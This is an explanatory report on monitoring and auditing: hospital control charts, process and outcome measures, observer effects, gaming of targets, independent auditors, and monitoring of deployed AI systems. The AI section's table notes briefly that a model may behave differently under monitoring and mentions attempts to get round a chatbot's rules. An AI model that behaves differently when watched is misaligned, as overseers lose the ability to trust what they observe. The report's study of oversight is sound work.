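There is also evidence from non-randomised programmes. Duclos and colleagues cite a study in which hospitals that joined a national programme for comparing surgical outcomes (apparently the US National Surgical Quality Improvement Program, NSQIP) did not improve as a result. They contrast it with a study in which alerts from control charts may have been associated with fewer deaths in hospital.

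Their explanation is that occasional comparisons between hospitals are poor at revealing sudden changes, whereas a control chart shows each hospital how its own results are changing. This is reasonable, but the contrast between the two studies only weakly supports it, because hospitals that join a programme may differ from those that don't, and hospitals usually receive an alert when their results are unusually bad.

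Unusually bad results tend to improve even if nobody does anything, which statisticians call regression to the mean. In the earlier example, 11% of a hospital's surgical patients have complications. Suppose that by chance the rate reaches 16% in one quarter and crosses the narrower limit on the chart. The expected rate for the next quarter is still 11%, whether or not anyone investigates. If the rate does return to 11%, comparing the two quarters would make it look as if the alert had prevented five complications per 100 patients, when it had prevented none.

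To avoid this mistake, researchers need to know what happens after a similar signal when nobody responds. Early 2RIS collected data that could help, because its charts also ran on units still waiting for their turn, where the researchers recorded signals without acting on them. They could compare later infections in those units with infections in units where a signal led to an investigation. That would test the response more directly than the overall infection rate, which also includes operations in units where nothing had gone wrong.

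## When is it better to monitor the process than the outcome?

Monitoring the process is usually better when research has shown that a step works and the outcome is too rare or too slow to reveal a change in time. An outcome measure can need hundreds of times as many cases as a process measure. But people can complete a recorded step without helping anyone, and they are more likely to do so if someone is watching or will reward them for it.

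*Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005), a reprint of a 1966 paper on structure, process and outcome, calls outcomes the "ultimate validators" of care but lists practical problems with them. Some take decades to appear. A death rate reflects both how much medicine can do about a disease and how well the staff did it, and a bad rate doesn't show where the care went wrong. Measuring the process shows only whether staff are practising medicine properly. Structure, such as equipment and staff qualifications, is fairly easy to record, but Donabedian warned that its link to process and outcome is often uncertain.

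### Why process measures need fewer cases

Suppose a treatment cuts mortality from 10% to 8%, and a hospital increases its use from 50% to 60% of patients. Overall mortality then falls from 9.0% to 8.8%. To detect a change from one share, *p*₁, to another, *p*₂, researchers need about this many patients in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For treatment use, *n* is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.1², or about 384 patients per group. For deaths, it is 7.84 × (0.0819 + 0.0803) / 0.002², or about 318,000.

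Most of this gap arises because the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected. The change in deaths is 50 times smaller than the change in use, so detecting it would take 2,500 times as many patients if both varied equally. Deaths vary less from patient to patient than use of the treatment does, which lowers the ratio to a little over 800.

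If feedback raised the use of this treatment by Cochrane's average of 6.2 percentage points, from 50% to 56.2%, then by the same formula a trial would need about 830,000 patients per group to detect the fall in deaths. A trial that randomised whole hospitals would need even more.

Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, made a similar calculation for heart attacks. They identified four treatments that trials had shown to save lives: aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta-blockers (which slow the heart) and ACE inhibitors (which lower blood pressure). They estimated that using all four in every suitable patient would cut mortality from 30% to 14%. They then imagined two hospitals with identical patients, each with 450 heart attack admissions a year. One used none of the treatments, and the other used them often enough to have fewer deaths.

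| Mortality in the two hospitals | Time to detect the difference in deaths | Time to detect the difference in treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 21% | 1 year | Less than 2 weeks (12 patients per hospital) |
| 30% and 25% | 3 years | About 3 weeks (27 patients per hospital) |
| 30% and 29% | 73 years | 4 months |

The comparison favours process measures in one respect, because a hospital that never uses a proven treatment is unusually easy to spot. It favours death rates in two others, because Mant and Hicks assumed that the patients were identical, which removed the need to adjust for risk, and made generous estimates of how many lives the treatments save. They acknowledge a more serious limitation, that they considered only these treatments. Deaths also depend on factors such as the skill of the team that responds to cardiac arrests. If such skills differ a lot between hospitals, death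 rates are more useful than they appear in the table.

### When the right steps explain little

Hospitals seem to differ in ways that process measures miss. *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (2006) compared 962 US hospitals on the official process measures for heart attacks, including aspirin and beta-blocker use and the time to reopen a blocked artery. Together, these measures explained only 6.0% of the variation between hospitals in 30-day death rates, after adjusting for patients' risks.

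A patient who chose a hospital by its process scores would therefore learn little about the chance of surviving there. The treatments may still work. In the earlier example, a hospital that uses an effective treatment 10 points more often has a death rate only 0.2 points lower, and many other differences between hospitals could hide that gap.

Death rates may not identify the best hospitals either. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, a review of 36 studies, found that studies using the same approach reached conflicting conclusions. For example, one study found lower mortality in hospitals that followed recommended processes more closely, but another did not.

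The evidence behind a process measure can also go out of date. In *Accountability Measures*, Chassin, Loeb and colleagues (2010) report that US hospitals gave beta-blockers at discharge to 87.3% of eligible heart attack patients in 2002 and 98.3% in 2009. They cite this as an example of the improvement that followed national measurement with robust measures, though they can't say how much of it would have happened anyway.

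Fifteen years later, *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (2025) pooled five randomised trials with 17,801 patients whose hearts still pumped normally and who had no other reason to take the drugs. Over a median of 3.6 years, 8.1% of those assigned to beta-blockers died or had another heart attack or heart failure, compared with 8.3% of the others. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly these events occur in the two groups, was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.07). The trials did not include patients with weakened hearts, who may still benefit. A hospital that now gave beta-blockers to every patient with a normally pumping heart would improve its score but probably do those patients little good.

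### Hand hygiene under observation

Many process measures depend on someone watching. Donabedian noted that doctors might practise differently when a colleague observed them, and he called measuring this effect an unsolved problem. Researchers now call this effect the Hawthorne effect and can measure it with electronic soap and handrub dispensers.

In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014), researchers recorded every use of the hand hygiene dispensers in two hospital units for eight months and tracked where the hospital's auditors were. Staff used each dispenser 3.75 times an hour when an auditor could see it, compared with 1.48 times an hour for dispensers out of the auditors' sight at the same time. The rate was only 1.50 in the few minutes before auditors arrived, which suggests the difference wasn't due to auditors visiting at busy times.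 Use inside patient rooms did not change significantly, so staff seem to have cleaned their hands more in the hallways, where the auditors could see them.

Counting dispenser uses doesn't show how often staff cleaned their hands when they should have. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, tried to estimate this in a German intensive care unit. A trained student watched openly during ten morning sessions and found that staff cleaned their hands on 70% of the occasions when guidelines required it. The dispensers recorded 3.9 uses per patient per hour during these sessions and 2.6 at the same time on days without an observer. To correct for the observer's effect, Rahe and colleagues reduced the observed rate by 24% and concluded that the real rate was about 53%. Their counts imply a reduction of a third, which would make the real rate nearer 47%.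 Both estimates assume that staff had as many reasons to clean their hands on days with an observer as on days without one.

The extra hand cleaning stopped as soon as the student left. The staff had recently received extra training and feedback and clearly knew what to do, so Rahe and colleagues doubt that more training would help. The size of the effect may also depend on who is watching. A well-known hygiene specialist had consistently recorded hand-cleaning rates of 80% to 85% in the same unit.

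The evidence suggests that observation inflates hand hygiene rates by varying amounts, so a hospital can't be sure from the observed rate whether the true rate is rising or falling. Purssell, Drey and colleagues, in *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, reviewed nine studies of variable quality and found effects ranging from −6.9% to 65.3%. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports rates of 65% to 71% with observers present in a Brazilian intensive care unit and 40% without them, although the lower figure comes from round-the-clock monitoring and so includes nights.

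Staff may behave better when they know they are being watched, which is called the Hawthorne effect. Using secret observers or automatic counting avoids much of this problem. If the monitoring is continuous, the effect could even be useful, since staff would be watched all the time.

### Reviewing every flight

Airlines come close to this kind of continuous monitoring. Recorders on an airliner store its speed, height, engine settings and many other values throughout each flight. In flight data monitoring, the airline copies these records after routine flights and uses software to search them for events outside preset limits, such as an approach that is too fast or too steep. Analysts then look for patterns. If many crews descend too steeply towards one runway, the airline can change its training or ask air traffic control to change the route. Airlines usually let only a few people see which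 pilots were flying, and one of them may contact a crew to ask what happened.

Recorded data show what the aircraft did but often not why. Pilots can explain why in confidential reports. In the United States, they can send these to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA's staff remove the names before adding reports to a database. A pilot might report a confusing instruction or a misread chart that had no visible effect on the flight. Like voluntary reports about drugs, these reports can reveal a hazard but not how common it is.

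The evidence that these programmes prevent accidents is mostly indirect. Fatal accidents have become much rarer per flight since the 1970s, but airlines also acquired more reliable engines, better simulators and instruments that warn pilots of nearby terrain and aircraft. A randomised trial that counted accidents would be impractical. If monitoring halved fatal accidents from one in 5 million flights to one in 10 million, a trial would need about 235 million flights per group by the formula above, or several years of the world's airline traffic.

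A trial of a process measure would be feasible. If 4% of approaches were too fast or too steep and feedback reduced that to 3%, researchers could detect the change with about 5,300 flights per group. They would still have to assume that fewer bad approaches mean fewer accidents, even though most bad approaches end in a normal landing. That assumption is reasonable because the mechanism is well understood: an aircraft that touches down too fast needs more runway to stop.

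### When a measure becomes a target

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. This observation, called Goodhart's law, is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose a hospital form has a box for "patient received discharge instructions". Nurses properly teach 40 of every 100 heart failure patients how to look after themselves at home, and tick the box for only those 40, so the ticks are a good measure of teaching. If the hospital is later judged on its ticks, nurses may start handing everyone a leaflet and ticking the box for 95 patients, while still teaching only 40. The ticks would then no longer show who was taught.

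Chassin and colleagues describe an official US measure of heart failure care. Good teaching and coordinated care after discharge keep heart failure patients out of hospital, but the measure recorded only whether staff had documented the discharge instructions. Researchers found no relationship between hospitals' scores on it and how many patients were readmitted. This fits Goodhart's law, but the measure may have been poor from the start.

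Another US measure, which did more damage, set hospitals a target of giving patients with pneumonia their first antibiotic within four hours of arrival, because some studies had found that early treatment improved results. Doctors often can't confirm pneumonia that quickly, and the safest way to meet the deadline was to treat anyone who might have it. According to Chassin and colleagues, the measure undoubtedly led doctors to give antibiotics to patients who did not have pneumonia. Extending the limit to six hours and allowing exceptions for uncertain diagnoses did not fix the basic flaw. As with the sepsis alert in San Diego, the measure did not count the patients it harmed.

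Money seems to make such behaviour more likely. *Reconsidering performance management to support innovative changes in health care services* (Anell, 2024) concludes from earlier reviews that paying hospitals and doctors for good scores usually has limited effects on process measures and none on outcomes. Some of the studies found that providers manipulated their data. By contrast, Anell says reports of harmful side effects from audit and feedback without payments are "virtually non-existent".

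That is probably too reassuring, because Brown and colleagues found manipulated data and neglected work through interviews and observations. A trial that measures only the targeted behaviour would miss both. Still, a doctor who gets a private letter has less to gain from faking her figures than a hospital whose income depends on them.

Hospitals can game outcome measures too. They can lower their apparent death rate from sepsis by diagnosing milder cases or avoiding the patients most likely to die. Lilford, Brown and Nicholl (2007), in *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice*, argue that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of care, and that this matters more when someone uses them to punish or reward. If a high death rate is due to bad luck, investigating it takes some of the hospital's time, but cutting the hospital's funding over it is unjust.

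### Choosing a measure

Chassin and colleagues propose four criteria for process measures that regulators publish or tie payments to. Strong research should show that the measured step in care improves outcomes. The measure should capture whether staff really carried out that step, and few other steps should have to go right before the patient benefits. The measure should also have little or no chance of causing harm. They judged that 22 of 28 national measures met all four criteria. Hospitals could still use the other six for their own improvement work, where there is less reason to game them.

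A reasonable rule is to monitor the process if it meets these criteria and the outcome is too rare or slow to show a change in time to act. Otherwise, it is better to monitor the outcome, provided there are enough cases. Outcomes are often the better choice in surgery, because two surgeons can follow the same checklist with very different results, and complications are common enough to count. The French departments could track theirs on quarterly control charts.

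The rule has exceptions. When a single failure would be a disaster, it makes sense to monitor the process, as airlines do, even if no trial has linked it to the outcome. The same reasoning applies to reviewing an AI system's actions before any of them causes serious harm. When a practice is new, outcomes deserve attention even if the process looks sound, because nobody yet knows what side effects to look for.

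A process measure also becomes less informative as scores approach 100%. Once nearly all eligible patients were getting beta-blockers, it would have been more useful to check whether they still needed the drug.

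## Do audits work better when the auditor is independent and penalties can follow?

Audits probably do work better under these conditions, at least when someone can check the facts against a clear standard. In India, auditors reported pollution far more honestly once factories no longer chose and paid them, and the dirtiest factories then seem to have polluted less. The certainty of a government audit reduced theft from road projects in Indonesia, and random safety inspections reduced injuries in California. But each study changed several things at once. Scrutiny can also have harmful effects: when two US states published heart surgeons' death rates, some surgeons turned away the sickest patients.

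Feedback to professionals is usually confidential, and nobody punishes a doctor who ignores it. Auditors and inspectors report to someone who can impose a fine, close a factory or embarrass an official in public.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures the plant's emissions, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. Normally the plant chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports high readings may lose a client. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees,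 so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers repeat a random 20% of readings without warning |
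| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had put 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the engineers put 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

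The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned them to. The improvement therefore came from the auditors' incentives rather than from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). This effect is less certain than the gain in honesty. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

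The way the regulator used penalties may explain why average pollution fell but compliance hardly changed. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in less than 10% of cases when the plant slightly exceeded a limit, but in more than 70% when the plant was at more than ten times the limit. The reductions in pollution seem to have come almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face these penalties if auditors reported honestly. Since the experiment did not change the penalties, it shows the effect of honest reports when a regulator already punishes the worst offenders. Honest reports might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

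Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They can't separate the effects of its parts, because they did not randomize the bonuses for accuracy separately, but reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, so they probably helped. It is also unknown whether the reform would still work after many years, because auditors might learn to collude with the engineers who check them.

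The same conflict of interest arises when an AI developer chooses and pays the firm that evaluates its model. Random checks could work here too, if a second evaluator repeated some of the tests. But two evaluators would find it harder to agree on whether a chatbot's answer was harmful than two engineers would to agree on how much dust is leaving a chimney.

### The threat of an audit

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with government money. The average project cost about $8,900. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects, but in randomly chosen districts, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain. The auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

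To measure theft, engineers dug ten small holes in each road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked about local prices and wages. Olken compared each road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material always gets lost in construction, so he also built four short roads to measure the normal loss.

About 27.7% of the spending was missing in villages without a guaranteed audit, compared with 19.2% in villages with one. The confidence interval for this difference of 8.5 percentage points just includes zero. When Olken included smaller structures such as culverts, the difference was 9.1 percentage points and statistically significant. An audit cost about $335, plus $31 worth of villagers' time, and prevented an estimated $468 of theft.

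The threat of the audit appears to have caused the reduction. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages that auditors had visited during construction did no better than those that had only been warned. These officials changed their behaviour before most of them had received any findings, whereas doctors who get feedback have to read it before it can affect them.

The penalties were mostly social. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were usually paperwork faults, such as missing receipts, that were not enough to prosecute anyone. Officials still had to explain themselves in front of their neighbours. In audited villages whose head faced an election within two years, only about 6% of spending was missing. Olken did not randomise the elections, but the result suggests that audits work better when officials have more to lose.

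As a side effect of the audits, relatives of the officials running the projects got more of the jobs. The auditors did not examine hiring. Officials may have replaced theft with favouritism, or they may have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work.

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. In some villages, his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials account for the money. In others, it added an anonymous comment form. The invitations increased attendance by about 40%, but each approach reduced missing spending by only about 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Invitations did reduce the theft of wages, perhaps because labourers came to demand their own pay. Nobody had as strong a personal reason to check materials such as gravel, which made up most of the cost.

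The comment forms seem to have worked better when village officials could not control who received them. When schools sent the forms home with children, missing spending was 5 to 9 points lower than in villages without forms or invitations, although the difference was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. When neighbourhood heads with ties to the village government distributed the forms, officials could influence who judged them, as the factories in Gujarat could. In those villages, missing spending was no lower and the comments were more favourable.

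Audits and villagers' monitoring may also interfere with each other. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a working paper that builds on the same experiment, reports that villagers' monitoring greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. Villagers may see less point in checking a project when professionals are about to do so. If the finding is right, Olken's average effect understates what villagers' monitoring can do without an audit, but a new trial should test it, because differences between subgroups found after an experiment can be due to chance.

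### Do the effects last?

The Gujarat and Indonesia studies were too short to show whether people eventually learn to evade or bribe their auditors. Longer-term evidence comes from California, where the state's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

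Levine (2012) testified to the US Congress that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The reductions lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. Costs may have fallen more than injuries because the inspections prevented severe injuries in particular, but a few expensive claims can also change the total considerably.

Random selection matters because many other inspections follow a recent accident or complaint, and injuries usually fall after a spike whether or not an inspector comes. The researchers counted injuries using claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, rather than firms' own records. Inspectors often tell firms to keep better injury records, which can make a workplace look more dangerous after a visit.

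The study found no sign of the job losses that critics attribute to safety regulation. By 2006, 4.4% of inspected firms had failed, compared with 5.6% of the others. Employment and total pay did not fall detectably. The estimate for sales was less precise, with a confidence interval from a loss of 8.4% to a gain of 8.8%, so a moderate loss is possible. For the average employer, a 26% reduction in claims would be worth about $33,000 over five years. Levine's broader estimate, which includes lost earnings, is about $230,000, but he says it depends on many assumptions.

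The study does not show that penalties caused the improvement. An inspector can order a firm to fix a dangerous machine, but can also point out a hazard that the manager hadn't noticed. If firms improved mainly because they learned about hazards, an advisory visit without penalties might achieve as much as an inspection. However, the comparison leaves out any improvements firms made because they feared an inspection. In Indonesia, the threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce theft.

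### Publishing surgeons' results

Publicity can be a penalty too, because a surgeon with poor published results may lose patients and reputation. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states' "report cards" adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were.

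*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) reports that early studies of hospital and surgeon report cards, mostly from New York, found dramatic improvements. Some poorly rated hospitals changed how they treated patients, and highly rated hospitals and surgeons gained a larger share of patients. But these studies examined only patients who had surgery. In a survey the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

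Risk adjustment does not remove the temptation to refuse frail patients if surgeons know things about their patients that the data leave out. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients with a 2% risk of death and 10 frail patients with a 20% risk, but the adjustment puts the frail patients' risk at only 10%. On average, 3.8 of her patients will die, compared with a predicted 2.8, so she looks like a poor surgeon. If she refuses the frail patients, both figures fall to 1.8 and she looks average. But if 30% of the frail patients die without surgery, her refusal raises the average number of deaths among them from two to three.

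To allow for such refusals, Dranove and colleagues studied elderly heart attack patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so surgeons could not choose who entered this group. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. After the report cards appeared, surgeons performed more bypass operations but shifted them towards healthier patients. Costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest.

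One benefit was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them, according to *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's, because other changes in the two states could have contributed to the results. The data also end about two years after Pennsylvania's first report, too soon to show whether hospitals' investments in better care eventually outweighed the harm.

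The Healthcare Economist blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) concludes from this study and one other that report cards improve quality only when they are public, which is too strong as a general rule about feedback. The French surgical departments that displayed their control charts in operating rooms had fewer deaths than the comparison departments, even though they did not publish their results.

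### When people have to report on themselves

In all of these studies, outsiders could measure what mattered by testing a chimney, digging up a road or counting insurance claims and deaths. Many mistakes leave no such trace. If a nurse notices that she has picked up the wrong drug and puts it back, nobody else will know unless she reports it. A hospital that disciplines nurses for such mistakes will probably hear about fewer of them, and lose the chance to prevent them by storing the two drugs further apart.

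This is the main argument for confidential, blame-free reporting, and aviation regulators have accepted it for decades. US regulators generally do not fine or suspend pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to NASA's confidential system. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

Blame also works badly when people have little control over the result. A factory can install a filter to meet a fixed limit on dust, but even a good surgeon can't prevent every death. Private feedback lets her look for causes without having to defend herself first.

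But penalties can sometimes make reporting more honest. Levine describes how US safety regulators fined a few large manufacturing plants millions of dollars in the late 1980s for failing to record injuries. Reported injury rates at very large plants then more than doubled. Plants could protect themselves from such fines by reporting more injuries.

An organisation could combine the two approaches by protecting people who report an honest mistake and penalising those who conceal a serious one. The penalty would be credible only if someone independent could sometimes discover what people had not reported, as the engineers did in Gujarat. None of these experiments compared blame-free reporting with penalties for the same kind of mistake, so they can't show how much less candid people would be under threat of punishment.

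## How are deployed AI systems monitored?

Staff monitor a model that predicts something, such as a patient's risk of dying, by comparing its predictions with what happens later. Chatbots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks through software) are harder to check, because there is often no single right answer to wait for. Their developers combine automated checks with human review and users' complaints. Many organisations seem to make little use of these methods. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. A hospital can still monitor a tool that came without a plan, but it has to work out for itself what to measure.

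### Six kinds of monitoring

In their report for NIST, Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories.

| Category | Question | Example of a measure | Typical obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of predictions that were right | Correct answers arrive late or never |
| Operations | Is the service reliable? | Response times and outages | Logs are scattered across many machines |
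| Human factors | Is the output clear and useful to people? | How often clinicians overrule an alert | Few users give feedback |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Attempts to get round a chatbot's rules | A model may behave differently under monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Use that breaks the developer's terms | Rules change and vary between countries |
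| Large-scale impacts | Is it good for people in general? | Changes in users' well-being | Few agreed measures exist |

Some of the easiest figures to collect are not very informative. Hyperscribe, made by the software company Canvas Medical, converts recordings of consultations into entries in patients' records. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Canvas employees, reports a median processing time of 8.1 seconds per segment of audio. In tests, automatic retries raised the share of completed notes to 99.6%. These are useful operational measures, but they don't show whether a note is accurate. One Hyperscribe note attributed a father's psychiatric problems to his daughter, and a note with such an error can be produced as quickly as a correct one. Participants in NIST's workshops worried about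 this "streetlight effect", the habit of looking for problems wherever data are easy to get.

Other obstacles affect every category. There are few trusted standards for what to measure, and a measure that suits a radiology tool may be useless for a customer-service chatbot. Monitoring takes money, computing power and specialist staff, and customers do not always want to pay for it. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) says most health systems lack the staff and funds to monitor their AI comprehensively. Vendors also release new features faster than their customers can check them.

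Often nobody can see everything that people do with a system. Employees may ask a chatbot work questions through personal accounts, which their employer can't monitor. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and run it on their own computers. The developer then can't monitor its use or withdraw it. Even when a company has logs, they may contain personal data that it can't legally share without consent.

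### Following a prediction model

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses a model called the Care Assessment Needs score to estimate the risk that a patient will go into hospital or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the version the VA introduced in 2019 to records from 2016 to 2020, with about 5.5 million patients a year, to see whether its performance changed.

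Monitoring usually starts with the inputs, because they are available at once. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers, call drift in the inputs data drift, and drift in how they relate to the result concept drift. To detect data drift, engineers compare current inputs with the training data. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts patients into bands, such as age groups. If *e* is a band's share of the training data and *a* is its share now, then:

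PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × log(*a* / *e*)

Suppose half of the patients in the training data were over 65, and now three quarters are. The index is 0.25 × log(1.5) − 0.25 × log(0.5), or about 0.27. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives 0.25 as an example alert threshold, so this change would trigger an alert. Researchers have also used CUSUM charts to detect drift, but according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, only a few reports describe monitoring systems in operation.

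An alert that inputs have changed does not show that the predictions have got worse. If patients are now older, for example, the model may be just as accurate for them. At the VA, 19 inputs shifted markedly, including the number of office visits and some blood tests. But when Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs they had linked to drift, its performance declined just as much. A model can also fail while its inputs look normal if a sign such as fever no longer means what it used to. Finlayson and colleagues believe this happened in Michigan.

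Staff need the actual outcomes, or ground truth, to check whether predictions were right. The VA waits 90 days for them, so nobody can fully check a December score until March. Meanwhile, staff can watch the predictions themselves. If a model that used to put 10% of patients at high risk now puts 20% there, either the patients or the data have changed. The VA's score would not show such a change, because it ranks patients against each other and the top tenth always counts as high-risk. Staff would have to look at the probabilities behind the ranking.

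They can also estimate the ground truth. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical tests that need few labelled cases, so a radiologist might reread only a sample of scans each month. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes using additional models to assess how far to trust a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. If confidence in a result is low, the radiologist gets a warning while reading the scan. However, models trained on similar scans can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that the result is correct.

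Staff can calculate a system's accuracy once they know the outcomes. Among veterans with scores in the top tenth, 18.3% went into hospital or died within 90 days of the 2016 score, compared with 14.3% for the 2020 score. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the drift produced 18,288 additional false positives.

Nearly all of this decline occurred because the share of all veterans who went into hospital or died fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. The model caught about 48% of them in both years. If a model always flags a tenth of patients and catches the same share of a smaller number of events, more of its flags will be wrong. That alone would have lowered the positive predictive value to about 14.4%. The extra false positives still waste staff time, but they do not show that the model had become worse at finding patients at risk, or that retraining would have helped.

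Staff should check calibration separately, because a model can rank patients correctly and still predict twice the true risk for every one of them. *Validation is not enough* reports that calibration tends to go wrong early and recommends recalculating it regularly, even from partial or late results. On a plot of actual against predicted risk, the points should lie along a line with a slope of 1. A lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low.

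An average can also hide a problem in one group of patients, as *TRIAGE* warns. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 91% for nine tenths of patients but falls from 90% to 75% for the rest. Overall accuracy drops by only 0.6 points. Another example rule in *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, which triggers an alert when two groups differ by more than 10 points, would catch this 16-point gap. But results for a small group vary more by chance, so a fixed limit will cause more false alarms there.

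Finally, someone has to decide what happens after an alarm. *Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease* recommends that hospitals define two or three triggers in advance, such as a sustained decline in calibration, and have a standing group respond to them. According to IHI, some organisations make three people jointly responsible for each model: a clinician who knows the patients, a data scientist who can interpret the figures, and an IT specialist who runs the system.

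Many hospitals have monitored their models less systematically. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 specialists, most of them in the United States. A senior informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, and that the hospital began with a rule to check each model at least once a year. Another specialist said that predictions always drift, partly because people get more done on Mondays than on Fridays. The specialist's team sets thresholds that allow for such patterns and tries retraining when a model crosses them.

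One person interviewed by Owens and colleagues had worked at an institution where a laboratory computer system produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. The system wasn't necessarily AI, but any model that used those results would have had false inputs. Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining AI, even at large academic hospitals. They interviewed few people, recruited partly through each other, so the study cannot show how common such plans are. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues have since published a monitoring framework from Stanford Health Care in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (2025).

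### When acting on a prediction changes the result

Suppose a model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of returning to hospital within a month if nobody intervenes. The hospital flags these patients, and nurses phone them and sort out problems with their medicines. This halves the risk, so about 20 patients return instead of 40. Comparing the predictions with the results would make the model seem to overestimate risk by a factor of two, although it was right about what would have happened without the calls.

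The model may also seem unable to tell patients apart. If another 100 patients have a 20% risk and nobody phones them, about 20 of them will return as well. Both groups then have the same result, but only because the nurses' calls reduced returns in the first group.

Retraining the model on these results can harm patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that a model retrained after successful interventions can underestimate the risk of future patients who may not get the same help. In this example, the new model would estimate a 20% risk for patients like the first 100. If the hospital phones only patients above 30%, it would stop calling these patients, and 40 in every 100 would return. Retraining the model again would raise the estimate back to 40%, and it could keep swinging between 20% and 40%.

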